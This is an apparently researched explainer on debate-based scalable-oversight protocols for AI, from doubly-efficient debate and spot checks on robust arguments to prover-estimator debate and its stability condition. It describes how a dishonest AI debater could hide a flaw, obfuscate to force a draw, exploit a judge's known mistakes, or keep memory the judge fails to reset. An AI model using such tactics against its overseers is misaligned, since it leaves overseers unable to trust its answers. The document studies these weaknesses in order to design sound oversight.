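A judge could also refuse to pick a winner. "Unresolved" is the most accurate description of a probability of 51.3%, but it doesn't determine what happens next. Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments in older forms of debate as a way to force a draw, while UK AISI calls them a winning strategy in its version of the same passage. Both descriptions can be right, depending on what a debater gains from a draw.

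In training, a draw needs a score. If each side gets half a point, a dishonest debater who would otherwise lose has a good reason to obfuscate. Scoring the proposer by the judge's confidence doesn't solve this, since the correct argument and the obfuscated one would each get 0.513. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs on mathematics problems, and the results were no better than those from training without a critic.

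When people use the answer to make a decision, "unresolved" amounts to acceptance if they go ahead anyway and to rejection if they don't. It is a separate option only if it leads to something else, such as a fuller check. A check that settles the question is worth doing if the effort is a smaller loss than both the expected loss from accepting, (1 − *p*) × C_FA, and the expected loss from rejecting, *p* × C_FR. For a judge who thinks the answer has a 51.3% chance of being correct and considers false acceptances ten times as bad as false rejections, the limit is about half the loss from rejecting a correct answer. Reading the other 950 steps would often exceed that limit, but it could easily be worth it for a decision such as whether to evacuate a valley.

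## Which kinds of checking tell a correct long argument from a flawed one?

A judge learns little from checking fifty steps of a 1,000-step argument if it has at most one flaw and that flaw could be anywhere. The judge learns much more if a false conclusion requires the proposer to make many mistakes. A single check can be enough if the objector can work out where the mistake is. In the last two cases, checking gives different evidence for flawed arguments than for correct ones, so the judge can accept fewer flawed arguments and also reject fewer correct ones.

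Suppose that at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be wrong whenever the conclusion is false. With exactly 100 flaws, the probability that 50 random checks miss all of them is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (851/951) ≈ 0.45%,

or about one time in 220. This is how the judge's confidence changes after 50 clean checks:

| Flawed steps if the conclusion is false | Chance that 50 checks miss them all | Confidence, starting from 50% | Confidence, starting from 5% |
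|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 51.3% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 59.7% | 62.6% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 99.6% | 92% |

With 100 flaws to find, even a surprising answer can win over a judge who began by doubting it.

This checking can also work when the judge makes some mistakes. If the judge wrongly faults one sound step in every hundred, a rule that requires two faulted steps before a rejection leads it to reject 8.9% of correct arguments and accept 2.0% of flawed ones. If each flawed argument had only one flaw, the same judge's two error rates would add up to at least 97%.

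The chance that random checks find a flaw depends on the share of steps that are flawed, not the number. Fifty checks work about as well on a million steps with 100,000 flaws as on a thousand steps with 100. But if a million steps contain only 100 flaws, fifty checks miss all of them 99.5% of the time.

In a conjunctive argument, where every step must hold, one bad step is enough to reach a false conclusion, so a dishonest proposer has no reason to add more. The protocol therefore has to find that one flaw, make it show up in many places, or check every step.

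### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe a protocol in which an honest objector can always find the flaw:

- The proposer writes out the whole argument in small steps. Where a step needs human judgement, the proposer predicts what a person would say.
- The objector names one step that it considers wrong.
- The judge reads only that step and the earlier lines it uses. If the step is right, the proposer wins, and if it is wrong, the objector wins.

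The objector can find the proposer's error without guessing, by carrying out the same instructions itself and comparing the results line by line. Every step is either a mechanical operation or a judgement that the debaters can predict, so the two versions must differ where the proposer went wrong.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument gets.

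*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge has to read when the argument is a computation made of simple logic gates. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the objector gives the address of a faulty one. With about a million gates, an address takes 20 binary digits. The judge reads those, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 digits. Doubling the number of gates adds one more digit. The paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, but an objector who only has to recompute the gates doesn't need that much.

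In the 1,000-step example, both error rates fall to zero if the debaters can check each step and the judge never makes a mistake. The judge has to read only one of the steps, so a dishonest debater gains nothing by objecting that the argument is too complex.

The judge's mistakes are more dangerous when an objector chooses which step to check than when the step is chosen at random. Suppose the judge would wrongly fault ten steps of a correct 1,000-step argument. A random check lands on one of them 1% of the time, but a dishonest objector who knows the judge's weaknesses can pick one every time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether their results extend to a judge who is wrong on some subset of questions.

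### Uncertain human judgements

People often disagree about questions such as whether a study has a serious flaw. The 2023 paper therefore has a second version of the protocol, in which the proposer gives a probability for each judgement instead of a yes or no.

The debaters then draw a random number together to decide what the argument will assume. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part. The result is random if at least one of them chose at random. If it is no larger than the stated probability, the argument continues by assuming "yes".

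The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. The objector can stop the debate there and dispute the 75%. The judge then asks many human raters whether they see a clear flaw, and the proposer wins if the share who do is close enough to 75%.

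The proposer wins at least 60% of the time if its claim is correct and at most 40% if it isn't. Taking the majority verdict of about 70 independent runs brings both error rates below 5%.

This guarantee depends on how much small errors in the judgements can change the final answer. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of every judgement by at most some small amount δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ. The number of ratings needed grows with K², because detecting a difference ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many ratings.

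K depends on how an argument combines its judgements. For 1,000 independent yes-or-no judgements, it comes to roughly:

| How the argument combines them | K | Ratings needed, compared with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement, picked at random, decides | 1 | 1 |
| The majority decides | 25 | 640 |
| Every judgement must be "yes" | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The protocol saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. An argument that needs every step to be true fails this test when its steps are uncertain. If the proposer overstates each of 1,000 probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, raters can't easily notice any single overstatement, but together they can raise the conclusion's probability from 37% to nearly 100%.

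With the paper's constants, the judge would need about 20 million ratings of the disputed step even at K = 1. Those constants were chosen for a proof, and a practical version could probably manage with far fewer ratings, but the number needed would still grow with K².

### When the full argument is too long to write

Both versions stay within the class MA because they require the proposer to write the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An AI system's reasoning may not take that form. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned quick methods from its training data. A justification that a person could check might be about as long as the data, even if the model reaches its answer in a few steps.

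The proposer can write fewer steps by returning to recursion and expanding only the step that the objector disputes. If each of an AI system's 1,000 steps expands into 1,000 steps that a person could judge, the proposer writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if neither debater knows which of the original steps is wrong, the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

The post suggests testing whether the proposer could know what it claims. In the factoring example, the objector could choose two large primes, multiply them, and show the product to a fresh copy of the proposer. If the copy confidently says that a range contains no factor when it does, the objector can prove it wrong by producing the factor. A proposer that fails this test isn't justified in making the same kind of claim about RSA-2048.

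This works only if the objector can create questions with known answers that the proposer can't tell apart from ordinary ones. The post gives a counterexample based on proof-of-work puzzles, where making a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one. A reader pointed out that the fresh copy could also say "I don't know". According to the reply, nobody knew how to make this particular protocol work, since it would need a usable definition of when two problems are similarly hard.

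### Making one flaw show up almost everywhere

A single flaw is easy to find if the proposer has to rewrite the proof in a form that spreads any mistake across the whole text. Computer scientists call such a text a probabilistically checkable proof. A theorem from the 1990s shows that any solution a computer can verify reasonably quickly can be encoded this way, so that a checker can learn something useful about whether the solution is right by reading just three randomly chosen bits. Repeating the test makes the checker more confident.

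A simplified case shows how one error can spread. Each of the 1,000 steps has an error value, which is 0 if the step is right and nonzero if it is wrong. Exactly one polynomial (a sum of powers of *x*, such as 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1) of degree 999 or less passes through all 1,000 values.

- If every step is right, the polynomial is 0 everywhere.
- If even one step is wrong, the polynomial isn't 0 everywhere, and it can equal 0 at no more than 999 points.

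The checker then evaluates the polynomial at a random point out of about a million, using remainders after division by a prime such as 1,000,003 to keep the numbers small. If there is a flaw, the result is nonzero at least 99.9% of the time. One check at a random point is therefore more likely to catch a flaw than 950 checks of the original steps. A complete protocol needs further tests to stop the proposer from making up the polynomial's values.

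Steps that depend on human judgement are a problem for this method. The checker might randomly pick point 48,213, even though the argument has only 1,000 steps. In a mathematical proof, the rule for a correct step is a formula, so the checker can apply it there too. But clause 48,213 of a 1,000-clause contract would be a weighted mixture of numbers representing all the real clauses, and a lawyer can't say whether that is fair.

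Theorists model human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works. A result *relativises* if it still holds when the steps of a computation can include questions to any such box. The theorem about three random bits doesn't relativise. UK AISI's alignment team has argued that a result of this kind is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. Chen, Kalai and Xi start from this view in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

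A database is an easier black box to handle than a person. Chen and colleagues show that if the steps only look things up in a database, such as a stored copy of the web, the database can be re-encoded as a polynomial so that the checker needs only one query to the encoded version. This could help with a long argument about what certain records contain, but not with one about whether the records are trustworthy.

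### Spot checks on robust arguments

When the black box is human judgement, Chen and colleagues instead restrict which arguments are allowed. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction ε (epsilon) of the black box's answers change. If the proposer reports a false output, it must have misreported more than a fraction ε of the judgements, so a judge who checks a random sample of a few times 1/ε judgements will probably catch an error. The argument with 100 flawed steps is an example with ε = 10%.

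Some restriction like this is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient protocol with a single AI system works for every computation that consults a black box. If the output depends on every answer from the black box being right, the judge has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. For example, the protocol could ask several people each question and take the majority answer. This reduces accidental errors, but it doesn't protect a conjunctive argument from a dishonest proposer. Suppose 100 people answer each of 1,000 steps, giving 100,000 answers. The proposer can still overturn the conclusion by misreporting about 50 answers on one step, or 0.05% of the total. Asking 10,000 people per step leaves the percentage unchanged. The judge would need about 6,000 random checks to catch the misreporting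 with 95% probability, which is six times the number of steps. To be robust, the argument would need different lines of evidence for the same conclusion, rather than more votes on each step.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give a cheaper protocol for robust arguments. It combines re-encoding with spot checks:

- The proposer commits to an answer for every judgement and to a complete record of the reasoning that follows from those answers, all in encoded form.
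- The judge's computer tests the encoding to confirm that the conclusion follows from the claimed answers. This part is ordinary logic, so re-encoding works.
- The judge picks some of the judgements at random and compares the claimed answers with a person's.

The proposer doesn't have to send the whole encoded text, which could be enormous. Once the proposer, an AI system, has settled on the text, the judge's computer saves a snapshot of it, requests one piece of the text, then restores the snapshot and requests another. The proposer can't adapt its second answer to the first request, because it has no memory of that request after being restored. This fails if a dishonest proposer can store information somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

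This protocol has no objector, so nobody can raise a complexity objection or dispute sound steps to waste time. An honest proposer always convinces the judge, and a dishonest one succeeds at most a third of the time, or much less often if the judge repeats the test. The judge doesn't have to assume that either of two AI systems is honest. The protocol also avoids cryptography. Guan and colleagues question whether it is wise to rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions while AI is subjecting them to increasing scrutiny.

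These guarantees hold only if the argument is robust. Suppose the judge wrongly assumes ε = 10% for a 1,000-step conjunctive argument with one flaw. Under that assumption, 29 checks are enough for 95% confidence, but they miss the flaw 97% of the time. The judge would then accept a false answer that the protocol seemed to rule out. A judge that rejects every argument not known to be robust would also reject correct conjunctive ones.

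Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. In place of a human judge, they used a small AI model that guessed the digit from six bright pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation collected the model's guesses for many sets of six pixels from a picture and reported whether a majority of them were a given digit.

The number of guesses in the computation ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but at every size the judge had to check only 74 to 80 of them (medians over up to 50 pictures) to keep the calculated probability of accepting a false output below one in a trillion. The number of checks hardly changed because the robustness stayed near 31%. At that level, the probability that 77 checks find no false answer is 0.69^77, or about one in 2.6 trillion. At the larger sizes, the AI system took about 60 times as long to produce the proof as it would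 have taken to compute the answer alone.

This is an easy case for the protocol, because the researchers kept only pictures whose result was already fairly robust, and a majority vote is almost the opposite of a conjunctive argument. They acknowledge that the judge could have estimated the majority alone, without any proof, by sampling about as many guesses. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does more with the answers, such as using them to choose later questions, but the experiment didn't include such a case.

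Human judges would also be less consistent than the model, which always gives the same answer to the same question. If a person disagreed with 1% of correctly reported judgements, 76 checks would produce at least one false alarm against an honest proposer 53% of the time. The rule would then have to allow a few disagreements, as in the example with 100 flaws.

### Letting a computer check every line

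Sampling is unnecessary if a computer can check the whole argument, as it often can in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a program can verify step by step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a proof assistant introduced in 2013. The program checks only whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which doesn't require understanding why the proof works.

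In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He released a four-page note and the Lean code, but no paper setting out the argument for human readers (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

The code had 17 million lines. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics that it builds on, has nearly two million, according to Lean's website. Someone who read one line every five seconds for eight hours a day would need about eight years to read the whole proof. If it had contained a single bad line, checking 50 lines at random would have had about a 1 in 340,000 chance of finding it.

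Any of the rules against obfuscated arguments would have rejected this proof. It would have exceeded any length cap designed for human readers, and an objector could have said truthfully that no judge would ever read it. A low prior would also have counted against it since, as Maier notes, people announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independently written programs accepted the proof. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent enough to rely on. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*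 (2026) records that one of the fastest checks took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a computer running 64 processes at once.

One checker in Sutherland's log capped the number of steps per file by default. It reached the cap on five of the 175,187 files, then accepted all five when Sutherland raised it. Two older programs stopped because they didn't support a type of definition used in the proof, and they reported this as a refusal to check, not as an error in the proof. A rule that treated "not checked" as "wrong" would have rejected a correct proof in both cases.

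People still had to check that the code proved the right statement, because a 17-million-line library could contain a flawless proof of something that only resembled the Riemann hypothesis. The statement takes a couple of lines in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had examined it and the definitions behind it. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. The text that needed human judgement was therefore short enough to read carefully, and a longer proof would not have lengthened it.

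### Questions that have no formal statement

The same division of labour is much harder outside mathematics. Nobody has a formal definition of a fair contract or a clear methodological flaw, and a definition written for one debate would need its own defence. If the proposer writes it, the flaw can be in the definition instead of the proof. A dishonest proposer could define "safe" for a bridge in a way that ignores wind, then rigorously prove that the bridge is safe.

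Formal proof checking would only partly work even for Barnes and Christiano's physics puzzles. Lean could check the algebra in the iceberg problem, but it could not check whether the equations included every force that mattered, and the honest side's argument had been incomplete on that point. An expert's justified hunch is even harder to check this way, because there may be no sequence of rules behind it to write down.

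Many arguments mix steps that a computer can check with steps that need judgement. A case that a bridge can carry its traffic might contain 950 lines of calculation and 50 judgements about soil, materials and future use. If a computer checks the calculation, a judge with time for 50 checks can cover all 50 judgements instead of a random twentieth of the whole argument. If there were 500 judgements, the same judge could check only a random tenth of them, and would miss a single bad one 90% of the time.

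## How does prover-estimator debate shut out obfuscation, and which correct arguments does it reject?

If an argument has more judgements than the judge can check and is too long to write out, the debaters have to go back to recursion. In ordinary recursive debate, the objector must find the false subclaim at every step, which it can't do against an obfuscated argument. In prover-estimator debate, the objector only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the other debater has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

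Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the proposer the prover and the objector the estimator. The main theorem in their 2025 preprint had an error in its definition of stability, the condition that determines which correct arguments can win. They corrected the definition in July 2026, and the guarantees below are from the corrected version.

### How a debate runs

The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes. The debate then goes through *d* rounds:

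- The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
- The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. These can depend on one another, so it can say, for example, that exactly one of ten subclaims is false.
- The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

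After the last round, the judge rules directly on the subclaim that is left.

The scoring tests whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and the prover says this is too low. The prover splits the claim into two subclaims that must both hold, and the estimator gives each a 90% chance, independent of the other. Those figures imply an 81% chance for the claim, so the prover gains the difference, 0.61, times the stake for that round. If the prover had said "too high", it would have lost the same amount. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. At the end, the judge's ruling replaces the implied probability.

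The stake grows by a factor of ρ (rho) each round, reaching 1 for the judge's ruling. The prover also receives a small reward at the start, proportional to the probability the estimator assigns to the prover's answer. This reward is at most 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

An estimator that denies a true claim can stay consistent by giving false estimates for the subclaims too. But it then carries a false estimate into the next round, and the judge eventually rules on one. The prover gains wherever the estimator returns to accurate estimates, and because the stakes are larger in later rounds, these gains can make up for the prover's earlier losses.

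### Why a hidden flaw earns nothing

Suppose a dishonest prover defends a false conclusion with an argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, the objector would have to pick one to challenge at random, and would lose nine times out of ten.

Here the estimator can assign probabilities that match its actual information. It assigns the conclusion a probability of 0 and treats exactly one of the ten subclaims as false, with a 1/10 chance that it is any given one. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the first comparison.

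The prover now has to pick a subclaim. If the judge can decide it directly, and the prover says that the estimator's 90% is too low, there are two possible results:

- The subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and the prover gains 0.1.
- The subclaim is the false one, and the prover loses 0.9.

The prover's average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. With *q* subclaims, the estimator gives each a 1/*q* chance of being false, and the average is still zero. The prover could gain on average only if it knew something about where the flaw is.

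A real prover might be able to guess which part contains the flaw. If it would guess the third part, the estimator should also assign that part a higher probability of being flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this precise with a notion called *indistinguishability*. If it rains on 10% of days, a forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" every day may know much less than a perfect forecaster, but you can't expect to win money betting against the forecast unless you can tell which days are more likely to be wet. Similarly, the estimator's probabilities are good enough if no test the prover can run distinguishes them from the truth, on average over the questions.

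The proof builds such an estimator from one that treats all combinations of answers as equally likely. If the prover has a test that exposes these estimates, they are adjusted to defeat it, and this repeats until the prover has no such test. A standard result about gradient descent, a method of improving a guess in small steps, limits the number of adjustments needed. The finished estimator uses the prover's abilities plus a limited amount of extra computation.

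This explains why the two debaters must be similar. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol, the reader Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes both have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If the prover were a much stronger model, it could make arguments that the estimator couldn't counter.

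### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has a completeness part and a soundness part:

- If a correct answer has a ρ-stable argument, and the prover can answer all the subclaims in it, then an honest prover's average payoff is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below P/ρ^(*d*+1) + η. Here P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η (eta) is a margin that can be as small as we like.

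A prover that answers every question wrongly can therefore earn at most η, and one that is right half the time can earn about half as much as a fully correct one. Soundness doesn't require a stable argument, so a dishonest prover gains almost nothing however fragile it makes its argument.

The required estimator is a circuit (a fixed network of simple operations) whose size is at most some constant times

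*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²,

where *n* is the length of the question in binary digits. Each operation may call on the prover. The circuit is large mainly because the proof has the estimator write out a probability for every combination of answers to the *q* subclaims. With ten subclaims, 2^(3*q*) is about a billion, while with two it is 64, so the bound strongly favours narrow splits. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, asks whether someone can remove one of these factors or show that it is necessary.

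The theorem's proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but nobody can build one by following the proof, because each adjustment requires the true answers, which could take exponential time to compute. AISI suspects that this can't be avoided in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a faster method would work. In practice, ordinary training would have to find the estimator.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so the prover may still win with some false answers. Li and colleagues point out that a good estimator may depend on the prover's strategy in a complicated way. The theorem therefore describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other finds the best reply. In their own protocol, the objector samples subclaims by a fixed rule, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. They expect that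 to be easier to train.

Both protocols also treat the judge's rulings as true. Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the 2025 post, asked what would happen if people always rated claims with negative sentiment as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks one, so it could force the estimator either to disagree with the judge or to contradict itself. Irving called this "a big issue". If people's judgements are biased, they could reach the wrong conclusion even after checking the entire argument, and debate would only lead them to that conclusion faster.

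### How much a small error can grow

A split is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε (epsilon) in each subclaim's probability, measured against the true answers, can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. This bound must hold however the estimator correlates its errors. ρ is the fractional block sensitivity in Li and colleagues' protocol.

Suppose a conclusion holds if more than half of twelve studies support it, and eight do. An estimator can deny the conclusion by claiming that two of the eight don't support it, without identifying which two. That would leave six of twelve, which isn't a majority. Each of the eight studies now has a 25% chance of not supporting the conclusion. An error of 0.25 on each study has changed the conclusion's probability by 1, so ρ is 1/0.25, or 4.

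Now suppose a conclusion depends on ten true subclaims that must all hold. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Its probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, but it gives the true conclusion a probability of 0. Here ρ is 10, and with *q* such subclaims ρ is *q*.

No split into *q* subclaims can be less stable than this. If the estimator gives each subclaim at most an ε chance of differing from the truth, the chance that any of them differs is at most *q* × ε. The conclusion can change only if at least one subclaim does, so every split is *q*-stable. The corrected theorem therefore doesn't exclude conjunctive arguments if the designer sets ρ high enough, but debating them is less efficient.

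We can find a minimum for the honest prover's gain by following the estimator's errors down the argument. Let e₀ be the estimator's error on the main answer, and let eᵢ be its largest error on the subclaims in round i. An honest prover always picks the subclaim with the largest error. In the first round, errors on the subclaims can account for at most ρe₁ of e₀, so the prover gains at least e₀ − ρe₁ times the stake. In the second round, it gains at least e₁ − ρe₂ times a stake that is ρ times as large.

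The two terms containing e₁ cancel, and the same happens at every step down to the judge, leaving a gain of at least e₀/ρ^*d*. The lie about the main answer lowers the prover's starting reward by up to e₀/ρ^(*d*+1). The gain is larger than this loss whenever ρ is above 1, so the estimator does best to tell the truth, and the prover keeps the full starting reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1).

For a debate with three rounds, this gives:

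| | Two-thirds majority of 12 | All 10 must hold |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 4 | 10 |
| Smallest parts in the full argument | 1,728 | 1,000 |
| Error on a subclaim after one, two and three rounds of denial | 25%, 6.3%, 1.6% | 10%, 1%, 0.1% |
| Guaranteed payoff for an honest prover | 1/256 | 1/10,000 |

The majority argument has more parts, but its guaranteed payoff is 39 times as large. The payoff also affects the size of the estimator. Detecting a prover that answers a tenth of its questions wrongly requires η to be less than a tenth of the guaranteed payoff. Since the size bound grows with 1/η², lowering the payoff from 1/256 to 1/10,000 multiplies the bound by about 1,500 for the same *q*.

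The definition in the 2025 preprint instead required errors to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example that if the estimator believes each subclaim with 90% probability, it should believe the main claim with 95%. The definition also required the estimator's error on each subclaim to be small regardless of the answers to earlier subclaims, which rules out errors that occur together.

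Suppose there are three true subclaims and the conclusion needs at least two of them to be true. If the estimator gives each an independent 10% chance of being false, the conclusion fails only 2.8% of the time. But the estimator could also assign a 15% chance to exactly two of the three being false, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false, but the conclusion now fails 15% of the time. The corrected definition includes linked errors like this, so ρ is 1.5.

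### The symmetry objection in a new form

A designer may not want to set ρ at 10, because that makes the guaranteed payoffs very small. Suppose the designer chooses 4 instead, and an honest prover defends a correct 1,000-step argument that splits into ten parts, each with ten subparts of ten steps.

A dishonest estimator says that the answer is wrong and that exactly one of its ten parts is false. When the prover picks a part, the estimator says that if that part is false, exactly one of its ten subparts is false, and so on, without ever contradicting itself. By the time the judge rules, the estimator gives a true step a 99.9% chance of being true, so the prover gains only 0.001.

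If the estimator had admitted that the answer was correct, the prover would have received 1/256, or about 0.004. The estimator loses less by denying the truth:

| Correct argument | ρ set by the designer | Prover's payoff if the estimator admits the truth | If it denies the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majorities | 4 | 1/256 | 1/64 |
| All steps must hold | 4 | 1/256 | 1/1,000 |
| All steps must hold | 10 | 1/10,000 | 1/1,000 |

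The estimator prefers whichever payoff is smaller. It prefers to lie only in the middle row, where the protocol wrongly rejects a correct argument because the argument is less stable than the setting requires.

"Exactly one of these ten is false" is a complexity objection stated as probabilities, and both honest and dishonest estimators can use it. The protocol improves on the objection alone by making the prover bet. A prover that knows every step is true gains 0.001 in every debate. A prover hiding one flaw gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, so it averages zero.

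But those 999 debates look the same as debates about a correct argument. Training takes 1,000 debates on average to produce one loss, which is as slow as having the judge check one random step per debate. Setting ρ at 10 makes honesty the estimator's best strategy, but it doesn't make the flaw easier to find.

Rare mistakes by the judge can also erase the prover's gain. If the judge wrongly faults 0.1% of sound steps, it approves a true step 99.9% of the time. This exactly matches the estimator's probability, so the prover's gain of 0.001 disappears. Halving the argument at each round instead of splitting it into ten doesn't help. After ten halvings, the estimator's error on a step is 1 in 1,024, which is just as hard for this judge to detect. With the two-thirds majorities, the estimator's last error is 1.6%, so the prover still gains about 0.015 despite the judge's mistakes.

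The judges in the physics debates faced leaves on which the debaters differed by at most 4 percentage points. To deny a correct conjunctive argument with 64 leaves, an estimator needs to be off by only 1.6 points on each leaf.

### Is it reasonable to give these arguments up?

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe stability as "required for usefulness, but not for safety". If a correct argument is too fragile, its prover gets a low payoff, and a developer can see from the low average that training hasn't produced reliable answers. A high payoff is evidence of reliable answers only if the estimator has become nearly as good as it can be, because a dishonest prover can also get a high payoff from a poor estimator.

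Brown-Cohen and colleagues also distrust fragile arguments because nobody can estimate the probability of each fuzzy judgement exactly. They think any argument made from such judgements deserves the same caution as a conclusion drawn from many studies. Scientists often remove one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes, and they are right to worry if it does.

The comparison works less well for a derivation in which each line uses the one before. People trust a long derivation because they can check each line very reliably, but ρ doesn't measure that reliability. It depends on how the subclaims combine, so a thousand lines of arithmetic have the same ρ as a thousand hunches that must all be right. If the prover can write out the whole derivation, doubly-efficient debate handles it better.

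In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. Barnes also called the paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected a change in the next version. Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. When Jacob Pfau asked for the reasoning, Barnes answered that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post. A protocol that is safe because it rejects both honest and obfuscated arguments does not solve the 2020 problem.

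Thomas Kwa then asked for an example of a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes replied in June 2025 that "a conjunctive argument, or a proof which requires all the steps to be correct" was excluded, because errors can accumulate in it. Barnes was describing the old definition, under which errors had to shrink. Under the corrected one, such arguments are allowed but receive very little reward. In the same reply, Barnes suggested that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree provides evidence about which debater is dishonest. This fits the corrected theorem well.

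Irving replied to Kwa that the argument has to be stable and compact, and that the prover has to know the answers to its subclaims. Without the last requirement, you could rewrite any problem as a polynomial, as in a probabilistically checkable proof, and produce as much independent evidence as you liked, but that evidence could consist of claims the prover can't answer.

Barnes hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would find a flaw if there were one. The two arguments about RSA-2048 differ in this way. Debaters who understand the mathematics would know which half of a bad primality proof to question, but not which range of numbers contains a factor. A protocol that used this difference could accept the primality argument even if it were long and fragile when written out for a layperson. Prover-estimator debate makes no such exception, because its completeness guarantee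 depends on ρ even when both debaters know every answer.

Nobody has measured how often useful questions have stable arguments. Pfau suggested collecting questions such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", with the proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could offer a different, correct proof of X, so checking its logic wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau thought this resembled research advice and wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such cases.

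Many arguments may also be stable except at one point, and AISI expects most practical computations to have such a point. For example, a prover might first explain what a vague question means and then give plenty of evidence for its answer. If the explanation is wrong, the evidence doesn't matter. The theorem can allow for fragile points that everyone, including the estimator, already understands, but AISI considers this assumption unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suggests proving that a weaker form of stability rules out deliberate mistakes, which should do more damage than accidental ones because a debater can choose where to put them.

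AISI also proposes aiming for honesty instead of correctness. When no perfect answer is available, the current theorems guarantee nothing about what the debate returns, but a protocol might still be able to ensure that the prover gives its actual best guess. This could recover some correct answers that a stricter protocol rejects, though supervisors would have to accept a guess instead of a verified answer.

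### Can independent evidence make an argument stable?

One way to protect a fragile argument is to support each step with several pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that enough independent evidence makes stable arguments possible. The method goes back to John von Neumann, who showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by having the parts vote.

Suppose an argument has ten steps that must all hold, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The argument then has a 35% chance of being right. If each step is instead decided by the majority of nine independent pieces of evidence, each wrong 10% of the time, a step fails only when at least five of the nine are wrong, which happens about 0.09% of the time. The argument's chance of being right rises to 99.1%.

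Brown-Cohen and Irving announced this result in June 2025, before the correction, and linked errors change it greatly. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one step fails because five of its nine pieces of evidence are wrong, and that it doesn't know which step or which five. Each piece then has only a 1 in 18 chance of being wrong, but the estimator has again denied the conclusion outright. With all 90 pieces in one split, ρ is 18, compared with 10 for the steps alone, so voting has made the argument less stable by this measure.

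The vote helps if the judge knows that the pieces are independent and can require the estimator to treat them that way. To lower the conclusion to even odds, the estimator would then have to give every piece about a 27% chance of being wrong. A judge can detect an error of 27 percentage points much more easily than one of 5 or 6.

Someone therefore has to establish that the pieces of evidence are independent, and checking them one at a time can't show this. Nine papers may all use the same faulty dataset, for example. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a forum post by an amateur, works through a case of this kind. If there is a 10% chance that a shared blind spot makes every piece wrong, the majority is wrong 10% of the time however many pieces there are, even though each piece looks 90% reliable when a judge examines it alone.

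AISI has the same worry about the judges. People share biases, so several judges may all make the same mistake rather than cancel out each other's errors. AISI asks whether debaters could argue about independence in a further debate, but that debate would need its own stable argument.

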